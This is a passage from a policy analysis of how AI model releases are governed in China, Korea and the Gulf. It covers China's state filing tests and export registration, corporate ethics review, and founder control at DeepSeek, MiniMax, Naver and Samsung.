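- Highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The company's committee reviews the project first. If the committee approves, the company applies to the provincial authorities, or to the responsible central department if the company is a centrally owned enterprise such as China Mobile. The authorities assemble at least five experts, none from the committee, who examine whether the approval followed the rules and was reasonable. They have 30 days, and their opinion needs the support of two-thirds of the whole panel. Follow-up reviews then normally take place at least every six months.

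The company's committee then makes the final decision "according to" the experts' opinion, and China Electronics News describes the same sequence. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the committee could approve a project the experts had rejected, though this seems unlikely. The experts see only projects that have passed the first review, so they can object to an approval but cannot revive a project the committee has refused. The second review is therefore a check only on lenient committees, which favours safety.

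However, the committee also decides whether a project belongs on the list. It could try to avoid outside scrutiny by ruling that a model cannot mobilise public opinion. Developers of general-purpose chatbots would struggle to argue this, because their products answer millions of people's questions about politics and news.

Under Article 26 of the 2026 measures, a project can skip the expert review if it is subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and that procedure also covers ethical requirements. Most public chatbots go through the state filing before launch. If officials accept that the filing covers ethics, outside experts will rarely examine the best-known Chinese models, and the company's own committee will usually be the only ethics body that examines them.

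## China: state approval and state-linked testing before release

A Chinese company may not open a chatbot to the mainland public until it has completed a filing with the state cyberspace regulator, and neither its chief executive nor its board can overrule a refusal. This makes the regulator's veto firmer than any internal veto at OpenAI, G42 or Naver. But the tests for the filing mostly concern politics, discrimination and other people's rights. They don't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the filing doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally or weights that it publishes for download. In October 2026 the commerce ministry began to register some open models for use abroad, but it seems mainly concerned with where Chinese technology goes.

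### How a service gets its filing number

State filing dates from August 2023, when interim measures on generative AI took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had issued them with six other bodies. A company must file a service if it is open to the mainland public and could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which a general chatbot almost certainly could. The procedure has four steps:

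1. The company tests the service itself, or pays an outside evaluator to do so, and writes a security assessment.
2. It applies to the cyberspace office of its province. The file includes the assessment and supporting material such as the test questions and the list of blocked keywords. Officials check the file and can question the model themselves.
3. The provincial office forwards the applications it accepts to the national Cyberspace Administration, which makes the final decision.
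4. An approved service receives a filing number and a place on a public list.

A company that builds an app on a model that has already completed filing usually goes through a lighter registration with the local office.

In practice, "filing" works like licensing. A company that fails at either office gets no number and has to keep the service closed to the public while it fixes the problems and applies again. If it launches anyway, the authorities can order it to correct the breach, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

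The regulator publishes its approvals but not its refusals, so outsiders can't tell how often it rejects a model, or whether it has ever rejected one over a danger unrelated to content.

### The pass marks

The tests come from a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, seven are violations of other people's rights, and two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

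| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of the 31 risks? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test prevents a developer from passing by training its model to avoid politics. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, and the model has to answer nearly all of them. The first test applies to the model's unprocessed output, so a company can't pass it by adding a filter that catches bad answers.

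Companies write their own question banks and must update them every month. For the first test, the 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the other 14. Companies choose how to spread the remaining 870 across the 31 risks. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy".

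Few voluntary frameworks contain anything as definite as these pass marks, which a company can't lower just before a launch. However, developers had some influence over them, as DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and 01.AI were among the organisations that drafted the standard. A company can also make the test easier by writing easy questions. The best protection is for officials to ask their own questions, and the standard is meant to guide regulators as well as companies. CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they update their models.

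### Which decisions leave the company

State filing affects the five kinds of safety decision very unevenly.

| Decision | What the state decides | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached a capability threshold? | Nothing, because the standard has no such thresholds | Whether to set thresholds, and whether a model has crossed them |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | The pass marks for content | Everything else, including safeguards against expert misuse |
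| May the model be released? | Whether a public service may open in mainland China | Whether and when to apply, and whether to launch after approval |
| May the rules change or bend? | The text of the standard | Its own questions and any internal rules |
| Must the model be restricted after release? | Whether to order a correction or suspend the service | How to monitor the model and when to withdraw it voluntarily |

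The state can block a launch, but the filing rules don't let it force one. An ethics committee or safety leader can still hold back an approved model if the company has given them that power.

The company also regains some control after the first approval. The standard requires it to carry out a new in-house assessment after each important update and keep the records, but the company seems to decide which updates are important. As with ethics review, it could present a much more capable model as a small change, unless officials insist on a new filing.

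### Published weights, internal models and weapons

The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content "to the public", and a provider as someone who offers it through an interactive or programmable interface. This definition covers a chat window but not a file of weights on a download site. Most Chinese developers also run their open models as chatbots in China, so officials will often have examined the same model or a closely related one. But they decide only on the chatbot, and none of the output tests measures what the model could do if someone retrained it to stop refusing.

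The drafters did consider models that run outside the company's servers. If a model runs on a phone, the provider must make users activate it through official channels, screen its answers for keywords and send it security updates. These rules assume that the provider still controls the software, which isn't true once the weights are published.

The 2023 measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a laboratory could use an unreleased model to automate its own AI research without filing anything. Google and Anthropic at least have thresholds for this kind of internal use.

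The 31 risks do not include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control by name. Some are broad enough to cover them, such as endangering national security, promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, so a careful company could well include questions about nerve agents in its question bank. But the pass mark is an average. If the company wrote 20 weapons questions for a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, and a model that answered all ten dangerously would lose only one percentage point. The refusal test is stricter, but a model can still answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and pass.

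An average is a reasonable measure for insulting or politically unwelcome answers, because the harm grows roughly with their number, but a poor one for help with a weapon, where one correct answer to someone able to use it could be enough. The tests also check for forbidden content and don't measure whether an answer would help a novice do something they couldn't do with a search engine.

The drafters had earlier included some of these dangers. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked Chinese institutions, traced the standard to a technical document whose initial draft mentioned AI deception and the production of biological weapons as "long-term risks". The first draft of the national standard didn't mention long-term risks. The drafters may have found them too hard to test, or too remote for a rule that every small chatbot company has to follow.

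Chinese officials have become more outspoken about such dangers since then. In September 2026 the AI regulator flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control, according to speech excerpts in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but expresses doubt that China's leaders use the term in quite the same sense as the international safety community.

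These statements have not yet changed the pass marks, and enforcement has focused on other subjects. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the stricter enforcement in 2026 to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules.

### Bodies that refuse and bodies that test or advise

Only two of the bodies below have a clear way to stop another organisation's release, though foreign observers often describe model testing as the work of "the Chinese government".

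| Body | Main role | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Regulates AI and runs state filing | Can refuse a public service in mainland China |
| Ministry of Commerce, with the science ministry | Controls technology exports | Can apparently withhold registration from a model bound for use abroad |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes and oversees the industry | No known veto over model releases |
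| TC260 | Drafts cybersecurity and AI standards | None of its own |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Tests models and drafts industry pledges | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Represents China in international discussions | None |

The Cyberspace Administration also writes binding rules. Its regulation on AI companions, issued with four other agencies in April 2026, took effect on 15 July, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

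The industry ministry could gain influence through tests. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A poor score would embarrass a company, and state customers might refuse to buy its model. But the benchmark would keep a model off the market only if a regulator made passing it a condition of approval.

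TC260, the committee behind the national standard, has no say over individual models, but the Cyberspace Administration can turn the committee's technical choices into conditions for launching a service. TC260 also publishes a broader AI Safety Governance Framework, which shows a much clearer interest in severe risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in the second version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. A third version followed in September 2026. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law, so a safety leader could quote the framework in an argument with the head of product but probably couldn't rely on a regulator to enforce it.

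The same is true of the ethics and safety guidelines that TC260 published in May 2026. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the guidelines, which call for ways for humans to intervene at key stages. TC260 describes them as a "principle-based and reference technical document", according to the World Internet Conference.

CAICT has tested AI systems for outside clients since 2018. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes CAICT's Fangsheng platform, which checks a model's answers for gender bias, violence and breaches of "public order and morality". Fangsheng also tests for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may reflect some concern about loss of control. Companies probably take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products. This gives them a reason to fix the problems CAICT finds, but a company that expects a bad score can presumably skip the tests.

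CnAISDA is even less involved in release decisions. AI Frontiers concluded that it is more of a platform for international engagement. Many observers had expected an institute that would test frontier models, after the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision system" in 2024. CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but CnAISDA isn't set up to do significant testing of its own. Concordia AI also questioned what mandate it had inside China.

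### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution that builds its own models, publishes many of their weights and tests other developers' models. Its stated aims are to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, but it also worked with Concordia AI to write the Chinese safety framework most similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

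The framework's early-warning indicators, called yellow lines, and its red lines sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, below the yellow line, the developer may deploy the model with routine monitoring.
- In the yellow zone, it should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model.
- In the red zone, it should suspend development or deployment.

Alongside the framework, the laboratory published results from testing Chinese and foreign models with software from the British AI Security Institute. The tests covered dangers that the national standard leaves out, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, strategic deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but many were in the yellow zone for at least one danger.

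It is much less clear who has to act on a result. The laboratory is not known to have named an officer or committee with the power to stop one of its own models. The decision would presumably fall to its director, Zhou Bowen, who has spoken publicly about severe AI risks and is also one of CnAISDA's leaders. The government could overrule him because it backs the laboratory, but there is no published procedure for that either.

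For other companies, the laboratory's findings are only advice. Concordia AI reported in August 2026 that several models had crossed a key threshold on its monitoring platform, but no Chinese rule requires a developer to delay a release after such a finding. The laboratory also competes with some of the companies whose models it tests, which gives them a reason to distrust a bad result even if the testers are scrupulous.

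The laboratory's staff may have more influence through standards. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher there, wrote a commentary for the Cyberspace Administration's website praising the second TC260 framework's aim of keeping AI under human control. A Wang Yingchun, apparently the same person, is also one of the main drafters of the national standard. If the next version contains a test for dangerous capabilities, the laboratory's researchers would be well placed to write it.

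### Export registration and open weights in 2026

Published weights were the largest gap in the state's control, and Beijing began to close it in 2026, though probably for other reasons. In July, the authorities talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that the limits were meant to protect national security and keep control of cutting-edge technology. The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

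On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and AI agents, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Companies must register before they export a listed technology. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said the rules target data, sensitive uses and computing power, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). It said they would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size, but leave most AI technology free to export.

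The proposed controls cover almost the opposite of what state filing covers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. The state wants more oversight when a company transfers the model itself or someone deploys it on servers abroad, as happens when a foreign user downloads the weights.

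The system was operating before the public consultation closed on 15 November. Yuyuan Tantian said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could publish models openly and license them overseas. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that it had registered several models, including some not yet released, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

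MiniMax's notice is the best evidence so far that a Chinese ministry has a say over open weights before release, but it only weakly suggests that anyone in the ministry considers whether the weights are dangerous. MiniMax didn't mention any safety test, and if officials registered a model before the company had finished testing it, they could not have relied on the final results. The "sensitive uses" category might cover a model that is unusually good at cyberattacks, but the other two categories are about where the data came from and who gets the computing power.

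Registration may also turn out to be a formality for most models. Concordia AI concluded that the controls did not mean the end of Chinese open weights. Catherine Thorbecke's opinion column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argued that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply, but was not doing so. That threat may matter more than registration itself, because a company that expects to need the ministry's goodwill next year will probably listen to an informal warning this year.

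### Does state review replace internal authority?

A Chinese developer's internal structure arguably matters less than an American developer's. If officials can refuse to approve a chatbot, withhold an export registration and summon a company's executives, it may matter little whether the company's safety leader has a veto. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes it as certain that the government can stop a company from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

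The inference is reasonable if officials examined these models for severe dangers. But state filing doesn't require such an examination, and no other routine procedure is publicly known to require one. Officials may have examined the models and found them safe enough, or they may not have examined them. Webster himself notes that Chinese regulation is unusually well developed for services hosted in China, especially on political censorship and monitoring, and he thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

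The evidence better fits the view that the state and the company's own assessors deal with different risks. The state checks content before a public launch and has begun to check exports. The company has to find out whether a model could help with a weapon or escape control, and decide how to respond. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it should delay publishing the weights by two weeks. Z.ai presented the delay as its own decision. If state review had already replaced internal authority, a regulator would probably have set the length of the delay, or at least announced it.

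State approval and state-linked testing could still overlap. The Cyberspace Administration could make weapons tests part of the filing, and the commerce ministry could ask for the results before it registers a model. This would give a Chinese safety leader an ally with real power, which assessors at OpenAI and Naver don't have. It would also give the state more influence over what counts as dangerous. Beijing may have the same mixed motives about cyberattacks as Abu Dhabi.

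For now, state review may weaken internal work on severe risks. A company cannot launch if it misses a content pass mark, but it faces no comparable penalty for never testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. A manager with a small safety team would be tempted to assign most of it to test questions and keywords.

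## Control by founders and conglomerates

Chinese state review mostly leaves severe risks to the companies, and Korean officials have no known power to block a dangerous release. Much therefore depends on how freely a company's own assessors can object. At several developers, these assessors work for a founder or family who rarely needs to overrule anyone. Liang Wenfeng apparently controls almost all the votes at DeepSeek, while Lee Hae-jin chairs Naver's board with less than 4% of the company's shares. Such leaders can influence who assesses a model, what the assessors earn and how much computing power they get for tests.

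### Who holds the votes

| Company | Leading person or family | Shares | Votes | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (November 2026) | Liang Wenfeng | About 67% | Apparently over 99% | Chief executive |
| MiniMax (April 2026) | Yan Junjie | 25% | 71% | Chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer |
| Zhipu (January 2026) | Liu Debing | 21% | Not clear, as allies may vote with him | Executive chairman |
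| Samsung Electronics (end of 2024) | Lee family and affiliates | About 20% | At most 15% in electing directors | Lee Jae-yong is executive chairman but not a director |
| Naver (November 2026) | Lee Hae-jin | 3.8% | 3.8% | Chairman of the board |

In April 2026, shortly before DeepSeek first took outside money, Liang raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake*. Two investment rounds had reduced it to 25.6% by 17 November, according to 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). A partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en owns 49.7%, two vehicles for outside investors own 24.3%, and a state AI fund owns 0.39%. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's direct and indirect holdings at 67.42%, which implies that he owns more than four-fifths of Ningbo Cheng'en.

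Liang's share of the votes is probably much larger. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and other investors invested in the two vehicles, both managed by a company that Liang almost wholly owns. According to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, none of these investors has votes except the state fund. If Liang also controls how Ningbo Cheng'en votes, he directs all the votes except the fund's 0.39%.

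Investors without votes can still put pressure on a founder by selling, but DeepSeek's first-round investors can't sell for five years (The Decoder, *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*). 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that some second-round investors asked for better terms and were told there was no room to negotiate. An investor who asked for a say over dangerous models would presumably have got the same answer. Microsoft, by contrast, got a seat on G42's board.

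MiniMax's founder, Yan, owns a smaller part of his company, but most of his shares are Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary Class A shares carry one. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that he holds 25.22% of the shares and 71.49% of the votes. The company sold 35.6 million more Class A shares in July, which would reduce his share of the votes to about 69% if nothing else changed. Yan can choose directors by himself, except for independent directors, because Hong Kong's listing rules remove his extra votes when shareholders elect or dismiss them.

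Liu Debing is less dominant at Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology. He held 20.82% of the shares in January 2026, according to etnet's *Company Information*. That is not enough to outvote the other shareholders combined, though some of them may be his allies.

The Lee family controls Samsung Electronics mainly through other Samsung companies. At the end of 2024, Samsung Life Insurance held about 8.5% of Samsung Electronics, and Samsung C&T, a construction and trading company, held about 5%. Lee Jae-yong held less than 2% directly, but he was the largest shareholder of Samsung C&T, which was the largest shareholder of Samsung Life. Korean competition law limits the votes of the group's insurers, so the family needs other shareholders to support it, or at least not oppose it.

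Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, has far fewer votes than its largest investors. *엔비디아, 네이버 지분 4.54% 확보…AI 팩토리 동맹 본격화* (변, 2026) lists the National Pension Service with 9.49% and BlackRock with 7.31%, and reports that Nvidia's new 4.54% stake would reduce Lee's from 4.03% to 3.84%. By comparison, Kakao's founder has 24%, according to *이해진 3.91%, 김범수 24%…AI 시대 창업자의 진짜 힘* (김, 2026).

Lee Hae-jin had influence at Naver even when he did not chair its board. During that time, he announced the company's first safety framework to heads of state at the Seoul summit, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. He returned as chair after about seven years away and has since taken a larger part in management, according to 정 (2026) in *AI가 깨운 '은둔의 경영자'···네이버 이해진, 경영 전면서 광폭 행보*. Shareholders could vote him out, but Naver's managers probably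 don't expect them to.

### Choosing the directors and combining the top jobs

Yan is MiniMax's chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. A safety officer who disagrees with the chief executive would normally appeal to the chairman, but at MiniMax that appeal would go back to Yan, who also heads the technical work under review. Hong Kong's governance code expects companies to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive or explain why they don't. MiniMax argues that combining them gives it consistent leadership and quick decisions. It probably does, and that would include quick decisions to launch.

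The rest of MiniMax's board doesn't make an appeal much easier. Four of the nine directors are executives, including two who lead the research on its language and visual models, and three are independent. The board reserves major decisions on risk management and "other significant operational matters", so a dangerous model could well come before it. But managers run daily operations, and the report doesn't specify whether a release is significant enough to go to the board. The full board met twice between the listing in January and late April.

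MiniMax has a procedure for independent review of deals with a major shareholder, but it is not known to have anything similar for releasing a model that its safety staff consider dangerous. In August 2026, it wanted to do more business with Alibaba, which sells it cloud computing and owns about an eighth of its shares. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) describes the steps. A committee of all the independent directors advised shareholders, an outside financial adviser wrote a separate opinion, and shareholders with an interest in the deal had to abstain from voting.

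Liu is Zhipu's chairman and Zhang Peng is its chief executive. Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026) lists three executive, three non-executive and three independent directors. An assessor at Zhipu can approach someone other than the chief executive, although Liu is also an executive and presumably wants the company's models to succeed.

The Alibaba Partnership, a body of senior managers, can control Alibaba's board with few shares because it has the right to nominate a simple majority of the directors. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Outside shareholders can therefore embarrass the managers, but they can't easily install directors who would be stricter about AI releases.

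### Careers, budgets and computing power

In a conglomerate, people at another company may decide a safety officer's next job. Samsung has a Business Support Office that coordinates strategy and senior appointments across its electronics businesses, so the executives on Samsung's AI committees may depend on a unit outside those committees for promotion. Seeing which colleagues got promoted can be enough to lead them to approve a model without being told to.

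Pay can have a similar effect on directors. Naver's board makes the final decision on the safety cases that reach it, and its chairman, Lee Hae-jin, receives a bonus that depends partly on sales. Lee earned about 1.6 billion won ($1.2 million) in the first half of 2026, almost half of it as a bonus. 정 (2026), in *최수연 네이버 대표, 상반기 보수 26억원⋯이해진 의장 16억원*, reports that the board explained his bonus by citing Naver's 2025 revenue and operating profit, and his work on governance and long-term direction. The board credited the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, with quickly adding AI to Naver's services. 정 does not report that the board mentioned AI safety in explaining either bonus. Such bonuses are normal, but they would give both people a financial reason to prefer a launch to a delay.

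A controlling owner can also limit safety tests by withholding money or chips, as Sheikh Tahnoon could at G42. DeepSeek's founder has had unusual control over his company's budget. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) explains that his hedge fund, High-Flyer, originally paid for the company. He also supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan in its first funding round. At MiniMax, directors and shareholders can at least see the broad plan for the HK$5.3 billion from its listing. The plan assigned half to computing infrastructure for model research and a fifth to researchers. It has no separate line for safety, though some of the research money may go to it.

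Suppliers have some of this power too. MiniMax expected to spend up to $115 million on Alibaba's cloud in 2026, and later raised that limit. Nvidia invested in Naver only after Naver had secured $9 billion of computing infrastructure. Both suppliers could slow a developer down, but they earn money when it trains and runs larger models, so they are unlikely to support a safety team that wants a delay.

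### How often independent directors object

Research on independent directors gives some idea of what to expect from people who are formally free to object. Every year, the Korea Fair Trade Commission publishes figures on several thousand board proposals at listed companies in the country's largest business groups. In the early 2020s, consistently less than 1% of these proposals failed to pass in their original form.

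That figure means that an independent majority on paper is weak evidence that any director will vote against management. It doesn't prove that the directors approved proposals without scrutiny, because managers may withdraw a proposal when they sense opposition or change it before the meeting, and most board business is uncontroversial. In Korean companies, an AI decision may not reach a board vote, because managers typically run AI matters and the board steps in only when the risk is material, according to Park and colleagues.

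Chinese data are better for studying individuals, because listed companies must disclose when an independent director dissents and why. Ma and Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that these directors tended to dissent after the chairman who had appointed them left, or shortly before a departure. If loyalty to the person who appointed them can keep directors quiet, it probably affects employees on a safety committee even more, since they could lose their main job.

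*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) is somewhat more encouraging. It compares directors who voted on the same proposal at Chinese public companies from 2004 to 2012, which controls for much of the difference between good and bad companies. Directors with more of their career ahead of them, or more reputation to lose, dissented more often, and dissenters later had more outside opportunities. Dissent was still rare, and it probably helped directors' reputations because it became public. A safety assessor whose objection stays in an internal file would not get that benefit.

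All of this research concerns ordinary company business, such as loans, appointments and deals with affiliates. Directors might be more willing to object when a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or they might be less willing because few of them could judge the evidence themselves.

### The case for a powerful founder

A founder with nearly all of the votes can stop a release within hours, without persuading a committee, waiting for a board meeting or risking dismissal. In July 2026, DeepSeek showed how quickly a company controlled this way can change course. Days after comments attributed to Liang went viral, it told prospective investors verbally that it was suspending its second funding round, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The round eventually raised about 105.5 billion yuan. A company that can pause a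 deal of that size could presumably pause a model launch too.

Protection from investors may matter more than speed. Delaying a flagship model is expensive, and ordinary shareholders might punish a chief executive who did so over a danger that never materialised. Liang told investors before the first funding round that he puts fundamental research ahead of short-term profit. Since they can't vote or sell quickly, they would struggle to change his mind. If he became convinced that a model was too dangerous, his control would let him act on that belief more easily than most chief executives could.

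But Liang also told them that he plans to keep building open-source models. The same control lets him publish weights that a safety team wants to hold back. Under founder control, the company's decisions depend on one person's judgement, which in turn depends on what subordinates are willing to report. Employees may hesitate to bring bad news about a model to a majority owner who has publicly promised to release it.

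American developers also have dominant founders. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held about three-fifths of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half at Alphabet, Google's parent company. All three had far more formal power than Lee has at Naver. A leader may not need shares to dominate a company. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, when he held no equity in the company, but he returned within five days, after nearly all of its employees threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

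The argument for founders is therefore a good reason to let them stop a release, but not to let them force one. A company could keep the advantage of speed by letting either the founder or the safety body hold back a model, and requiring both to agree before it launches. Anthropic's rule that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together comes close to this. This arrangement would offer little protection at DeepSeek or MiniMax if the founder could replace the safety officer at will.

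### Evidence of actual independence

The most useful evidence would be a case in which the founder wanted to launch, the safety body refused, and the refusal held. If both wanted to wait, the case would be much less informative, because the founder's wishes would explain the delay equally well. Outsiders would need a record of what the founder wanted before the decision, such as an internal message or a launch date already promised to customers.

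How objectors are treated afterwards matters almost as much. If the head of safety still had the job, the staff and the computing budget a year later, other employees would have reason to think that objecting was safe. A quiet transfer would suggest the opposite, although one transfer could have many explanations. The Chinese research on dissent suggests also checking whether a safety committee becomes more critical after the executive who appointed its members leaves. If it does, the members were probably holding back before.

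Companies could publish some information about their release decisions without revealing anything dangerous. MiniMax discloses that every director attended both board meetings in early 2026, but attendance doesn't show whether anyone disagreed. The company could also report how many releases the board or a safety body considered, how many it delayed and how many dissenting votes there were. It could commit to a testing budget before anyone knows the results and explain any later cut.

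DeepSeek may soon have to disclose more about its ownership because it is preparing to list in Shanghai. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) relays market reports that the company plans to file a prospectus at the end of 2026. The prospectus should clarify who controls Ningbo Cheng'en and who sits on the board. It is less likely to reveal whether anyone at the company has ever held back a release by telling Liang that the model wasn't ready.

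## Evidence that a safety body changed a release

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, the clearest case of a Chinese, Gulf or Korean developer holding back a model because it was dangerous. Z.ai is not known to have said which person or committee made the decision. Most of the other well-known changes to releases followed a regulator's intervention or complaints about a product already in use, or had commercial or political causes. G42's rules allow its committees to stop a project, but its 2025 transparency report neither names nor counts any project that they stopped.

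### Grades of evidence

The strongest evidence would be a dated decision by a named body that delayed, restricted or cancelled a release for a stated safety reason. Outsiders need the date to tell whether the decision came before the launch or after a scandal, and the name to tell whether a safety committee refused the release or the chief executive changed plans. They need the stated reason because a delay may have another cause, such as a late delivery of chips.

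| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documented decision, with a date, a body, a change and a safety reason | A safety body changed a release | Whether the chief executive wanted to wait anyway |
| Changed model, with test results before and after | Safety work altered the product | Whether the launch would have waited if the fix had failed |
| Stated power to stop projects | The body has authority on paper | Whether it has ever used that authority |
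| Unexplained delay | The launch slipped | Almost everything else |

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes close to a documented decision, but the company hasn't said who decided.

Changing a model before release may help users more than cancelling it. If testers find that a model answers 12% of dangerous questions and the released version answers only 1%, someone has made a useful improvement. But engineers might have made the same fix without a safety body, and the figures don't show what would have happened if the model had still answered 12% of them on launch day.

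The stated reason for a delay also needs checking, because a company often has several reasons and will probably mention the most flattering one. Safety reasons concern harm a model might do to people or help someone do to them. Commercial reasons concern money, performance or rivals, legal reasons concern permission or compliance, and censorship concerns politically unwelcome answers. How the delay ended can help identify the main reason. If a certificate was enough, the reason was mainly legal. If the developer had to retrain the model or add safeguards, safety is more plausible, although censorship can require retraining too.

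### G42: rules without a case

When G42 launched its safety framework in February 2025, it promised a transparency report "sharing key safety insights and risk assessments". In the report, published that October, G42 wrote that a team may launch a system only after satisfactorily completing the pre-deployment assessment. G42 also says its committees can refuse a project before development. It doesn't say when a committee last blocked a launch or refused a project, or which project was involved.

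None of the report's three case studies describes a project that a committee refused or sent back. They cover a research laboratory for socially useful AI, a programme that trains Emiratis to label data and test models, and the benchmarks that G42 companies have built for medical, Arabic and energy AI. The closest thing to a before-and-after result is a 13% improvement in Arabic speech recognition accuracy, which is a measure of performance, not safety.

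G42 should be able to provide better evidence from the records it says it keeps. Its Review Committee documents reviews and decisions in detail. A Model Repository tracks every model from the design phase, including updates, tests and risk assessments, and a separate repository stores the risk assessments so that staff can detect patterns. G42 could use these records to report how many projects its committees reviewed, sent back and stopped, without identifying customers. The Model Repository was new in October 2025, so figures for earlier years may not exist.

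Even a count of zero refusals would be informative if G42 also published the number of reviews. Zero refusals in five reviews would mean very little, but zero in 500 would suggest that the committees mostly advise or that teams bring them only safe projects. The next annual report would be the natural place for these figures. Individual cases might appear in the Responsible AI Compendium that G42 lists among its publications.

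A refusal at the Technology Innovation Institute or Humain would be even harder to see from outside.

### Naver's progress report and its 10,000 checks

In its second framework, Naver promised to regularly share the "activities and outcomes" of its safety work. In September 2026, it published an AI Safety Progress Report with examples of how it had applied the framework to real services, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*. 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) puts the scale at 110 separate risks and 10,000 checks.

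These figures measure how much checking Naver did. They don't show whether the checks changed a release, because a company can run 10,000 checks and still launch everything on schedule. If 1% of Naver's checks had failed, it would have had 100 failures to deal with, and its response to them would be better evidence than the total. One of Naver's examples would count as evidence of a changed release only if it described what the AI Safety Center found and what the service team then altered or postponed.

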